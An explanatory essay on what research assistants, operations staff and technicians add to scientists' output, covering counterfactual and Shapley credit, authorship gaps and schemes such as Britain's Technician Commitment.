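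Suppose two scientists have the same money and time, but one produces 1 unit of research a year and the other 29. If an assistant raises each scientist's output by 5%, the first gains 0.05 units and the second 1.45. If the assistant instead adds a fixed amount of output, both gain the same. We can't tell from the survey which is right, because the formula for Y already assumes that talent and other inputs are complements.

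The gap shrinks if the stronger scientist already has more help. Suppose the weaker scientist has one member of staff and the stronger has ten. Under the multiplicative formula with an exponent of 0.2 for support, one more person adds 0.15 units for the weaker scientist and 0.88 for the stronger. The stronger scientist's gain is then six times as large, instead of 29 times. Bertolotti and colleagues find that more productive professors tend to have more funding and research time, though often less than they should have under the model.

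A more basic objection is that these estimates are professors' beliefs about their own productivity. If those at the top overestimate theirs by a factor of two and those at the bottom underestimate theirs by the same factor, the true ratio is about 7. The estimates rise with publications and citations, and citations in the sample are at least as unequal, with a ratio of 56. But citations partly reflect the resources a scientist already has. Bertolotti and colleagues treat their figures as plausible upper bounds.

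Even if the differences are real, an assistant has to find the right scientist. Rank, tenure, age, gender and professors' descriptions of their own work did little to predict who had too few resources for their productivity, though women had about $10,000 a year less in research funding than the model recommends. Scientists with more grants, papers and citations tended to have somewhat more resources than the model recommends, so the most-cited person in a department may need an assistant less than their colleagues do.

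Choosing the wrong scientist to help matters less than a ratio of 29 suggests. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a scientist at the 90th percentile is 5.4 times as productive as the median one. But a few very productive people pull up the average, so a scientist picked at random is on average 2.4 times as productive as the median. Helping someone known to be at the 90th percentile is therefore worth about 2.3 times as much, in expectation, as helping someone picked at random.

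### What the next candidate would have done

All of this concerns the value of the post. Someone deciding whether to apply also needs to know their counterfactual value, which is the gain over what would happen if they didn't apply. This is usually the gain over hiring the next candidate.

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, used this idea as one of four arguments for taking a high-paying job and giving the earnings away. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours gave the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have done most of the operations, so the surgeon's choice saved far fewer than 100 lives.

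80,000 Hours later decided that people were taking the replaceability argument too far. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it points out that an employer may fail to fill a post, that the best candidate may be much better than the second best, and that the person who misses out can do something useful elsewhere. The organisation apologised because some people may have turned down valuable jobs on the grounds that anyone could do them.

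An example shows how much these points matter. Suppose an institute with ten scientists, each producing one unit of research a year, wants an operations manager. The best applicant would raise everyone's output by 6%, or 0.6 units in total, and the second-best by 4.5%, or 0.45. If the best applicant declines, there is a 20% chance that the post stays empty for the year. The best applicant's counterfactual value is then

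0.8 × (0.6 − 0.45) + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24 units

That is two-fifths of what the manager appears to contribute. If the second-best applicant would do 0.1 units of good elsewhere, taking the job adds another 0.08, because there is a four-in-five chance that it frees that person to go elsewhere.

Now suppose the same person could instead be a researcher at the institute and produce one unit a year. Hundreds of people want that job, so the institute would almost certainly fill it anyway, and the next candidate would produce 0.9 units. The person would therefore add barely more than 0.1 units, less than half of what they would add in the operations job, even though their visible output would be larger as a researcher. They would add more as a researcher than in operations if the institute had several equally good operations managers to choose from.

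An employer deciding whether to have an operations manager at all should count the whole gain of 0.6, and should use that figure in the hiring rule for a team. The 0.24 matters only to applicants. 80,000 Hours suggests they estimate it by asking the employer what it would do if they turned the job down.

### Can helping an outstanding researcher match doing research?

Career advisers often recommend support work, arguing that an assistant shares in a great scientist's achievements. According to 80,000 Hours' *Become an executive assistant for someone doing especially high-impact work*, a very good assistant can make someone 10% more productive, which is like having a tenth of that person's impact. 80,000 Hours says it based this advice on a shallow investigation.

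The 10% is plausible. Professors in the survey spent an average of 18.5 hours a week on research and 7.5 on administration. If an assistant takes over half the administration and two-thirds of the freed time goes to research, research time rises by 2.5 hours. With an exponent of 0.6 for scientists' time, output rises by about 8%, or by 15% if the assistant takes over all the administration. Neither workload would fill an assistant's week, so the assistant could help other people too.

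But adding a tenth to someone's output is worth more than your own research only if they are more than ten times as productive as you would be. The table shows what a 10% gain is worth if you would otherwise be a median researcher with the same money and time. It uses the bell curve again, once with the survey's lower ratio of 29 and once with the ratio of 7 that would remain after correcting for the overconfidence described above.

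| Scientist helped | Gain if the ratio is 29 | Gain if the ratio is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10 of a median researcher | 0.10 |
| 90th percentile | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 99th percentile | 2.1 | 0.58 |

On these figures, the assistant does more good than the median researcher only by working for a researcher in about the top 4% if the ratio is 29, or the top 0.1% if it is 7. Someone who would make a poor researcher gives up much less by becoming an assistant.

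The table doesn't account for who would take each job if you didn't, which could favor either choice. If you would raise the scientist's output by 10% and another assistant would have raised it by 7%, you add only 3%. If you turn down a research job and an equally good person takes it, almost no research is lost. *To PA or not to PA?*, a guide for people considering assistant work in the effective altruism movement, describes demand for assistants as much higher than readers expect. If so, assistant jobs are more likely to stay empty, and filling one is worth more.

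Support staff also do more than save time. 80,000 Hours once described how Tanya Singh freed several hours of Nick Bostrom's week at the Future of Humanity Institute, in effect providing more of his time than any donor could buy. Tara Mac Aulay objected in another interview that good operations staff also find bottlenecks, which lets an organisation do things it couldn't do before. Getting an institute out of a hiring freeze, for example, could be worth far more than saving anyone a tenth of their time.

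An employer can compare the value of the 10% gain with the assistant's salary. 80,000 Hours' *Executive Assistant to the CEO* offered £41,000 to £75,000. A 10% gain in the chief executive's output would cover the lower salary if that output is worth at least £410,000 a year, and the higher salary if it is worth at least £750,000.

### Why credit for joint work doesn't add up

Suppose a scientist alone would write two papers a year, a technician alone would write none, and together they would write three. Losing the technician would mean one paper fewer, and losing the scientist would mean three fewer. If each is credited with the papers that would be lost without them, the credit adds up to four papers, although they wrote only three.

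If each person's worth is measured by what would be lost without them, the total can exceed the value of the project, and the excess grows with the number of essential people. If a project needs its scientist, its technician and its grants manager, a funder that paid each of them the project's full value would pay for it three times. The measure can also give too little credit. If either of two technicians could run the microscope alone, the laboratory would lose nothing if one left, so neither would get any credit, even though the laboratory would lose a great deal if both left.

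Counterfactual values are still the right numbers for deciding about one person. The laboratory should keep the technician if one more paper is worth the salary, regardless of who gets the credit. Problems begin when an organisation adds up the counterfactual values of all its staff, or when everyone on a project counts the whole project as their own impact.

Economists often use the Shapley value to divide credit so that the shares add up to the team's total output. Each person's share is the average of what they add when they join the team, taken over every possible order of joining. If the technician joins first, the technician adds nothing and the scientist then adds three papers. If the scientist joins first, the scientist adds two and the technician one. The averages are 2.5 papers for the scientist and 0.5 for the technician. This is a reasonable way to share a prize, but the laboratory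 shouldn't use it to decide whether the technician is worth the salary, because without the technician it would lose a whole paper, not half of one.

### Who gets named on papers

In *Women are credited less in science than men*, Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022) matched the payroll records of 128,859 people on American university research teams to the teams' papers and patents over about three years.

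| Job | Share of people paid | Ever named as author or inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 14.9% | 45.7% |
| Postdocs | 8.6% | 25.2% |
| Graduate students | 24.2% | 18.7% |
| Research staff | 35.4% | 8.6% |
| Undergraduates | 17.0% | 2.6% |

Research staff were the largest group, and more than nine in ten of them never appeared on a paper or patent. Many may not have done the kind of work that earns authorship, but that is less likely to explain why 11.0% of the men were named and only 6.6% of the women. The men and women may do somewhat different jobs under the same broad title. But across all jobs, women were 13% less likely than men to be named on a given article after Ross and colleagues adjusted for job title, days worked and team.

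Authorship helps technicians' careers much more than acknowledgements do. Harikae (2023) surveyed 119 technicians at Imperial College London for *Authorship & Acknowledgement of Technicians*. When asked how authorship had helped their careers, 52% said they had mentioned it at job interviews. For acknowledgements, the figure was 12%, and 56% had made no use of them. One technician pointed out that nobody indexes acknowledgements. Most of the technicians named as authors hadn't had to ask. But one reported being named only once in seven years of constant technical help, in a group with no rule about how much work earned authorship.

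The organisers of ISCHEMIA, a large clinical trial, found a way to solve the indexing problem. They awarded authorship by a points system and submitted a list of everyone else who had contributed, including the coordinators at each hospital, with every manuscript. Searching *PubMed* for a coordinator's name then brings up the paper, according to *A point-based system to determine authorship eligibility in a large clinical trial*. Williams recommends CRediT, a standard list of roles such as software, data curation and validation, which journals can attach to each author's name. CRediT makes an author's contribution clearer, but it doesn't help a technician who isn't an author.

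### Pay, turnover and careers

Pay is a poor guide to what support staff are worth. An assistant to a scientist at the 90th percentile might add five times as much research as an assistant to a median one, but a university will probably put both on the same pay grade. An employer also has little reason to pay much more than it would cost to hire the next candidate. If many people could do the job, the salary will be low even when the work is essential, and most of the benefit will go to the scientist and the university.

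Little is known about how long support staff stay. The TALENT Commission, an inquiry into technical careers in British universities and research institutes, could only estimate the number of technicians at between 30,000 and 50,000. Without a better count, nobody can calculate what share leave each year. The commission wants a new classification of technical jobs and regular data from employers.

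Surveys provide more evidence on why people might leave. *Making the invisible visible* (Thompson, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 620 responses from staff at shared imaging facilities in 43 countries. It describes a cycle in which specialists who get little credit find it harder to prove their value, so they have less chance of promotion or secure funding, and facilities struggle to keep them. Euro-BioImaging's *New global study highlights career challenges and opportunities for imaging scientists* adds that many jobs depend on short-term project money. People in these jobs can lose them when there is a gap between grants, however useful they are.

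The cycle is plausible, but the surveys can't show that more credit would make people stay. Staff who felt overlooked were probably more likely to respond. Conditions also differ between places. In *From Recruitment to Retirement*, a survey of staff at Swedish research facilities, 88% had permanent contracts, although there were only 27 responses.

Even a secure technician's job may offer no way to advance. Universities promote academics for papers and grants, which technicians seldom get in their own names, and a technician at the top of the scale may have to become a manager or leave. Akhtar argues in *The UK's technical skills shortage is really a pathways problem* that training more people won't solve the shortage unless they can progress in technical careers.

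### What recognition schemes have changed

The best-known attempt to improve matters is Britain's Technician Commitment, which began in 2017 with 36 universities and research institutes. Members assess how they treat technicians, publish a plan and report on their progress. By 2026 it had more than 150 member and supporter organisations in six countries, and their plans contained over 3,500 actions.

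Some of these actions are concrete. Lancaster University's *Technician Commitment* page describes a career framework that sets out the skills technicians need to progress. Imperial gave its technicians guidance on authorship after Harikae's survey and publicly encouraged lead authors to acknowledge technical work. It did not require them to, although some technicians had wanted a requirement.

In 2021 the scheme commissioned an outside review, which surveyed technicians and the people who led the work at each institution. The summary, Technician Commitment (2021), reports that about one in three technicians thought the scheme had brought them more recognition, but only one in five thought it had improved career development. The leaders saw more progress than the technicians did, and many technicians still felt they had reached a career ceiling.

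Technicians also seem to get less recognition than academics' views of them would suggest. Harris reports in *Better recognition and opportunities for technical staff would improve research culture* that more than four-fifths of academics consider technicians a crucial part of the research team. Yet 63% of the 1,766 technicians in the TALENT survey thought technical staff did not get appropriate credit for their research contributions, according to Research Professional News' *Lack of recognition is “exacerbated by a lack of understanding”*. The survey was from early 2021, so the figure may have improved since.

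The number of planned actions doesn't show whether technicians now earn more, stay longer or appear on more papers. Universities joined the scheme in different years, so researchers could compare how turnover changed after each one joined with how it changed over the same period at universities that hadn't yet joined. This comparison would require the staff records that the TALENT Commission asked employers to keep.
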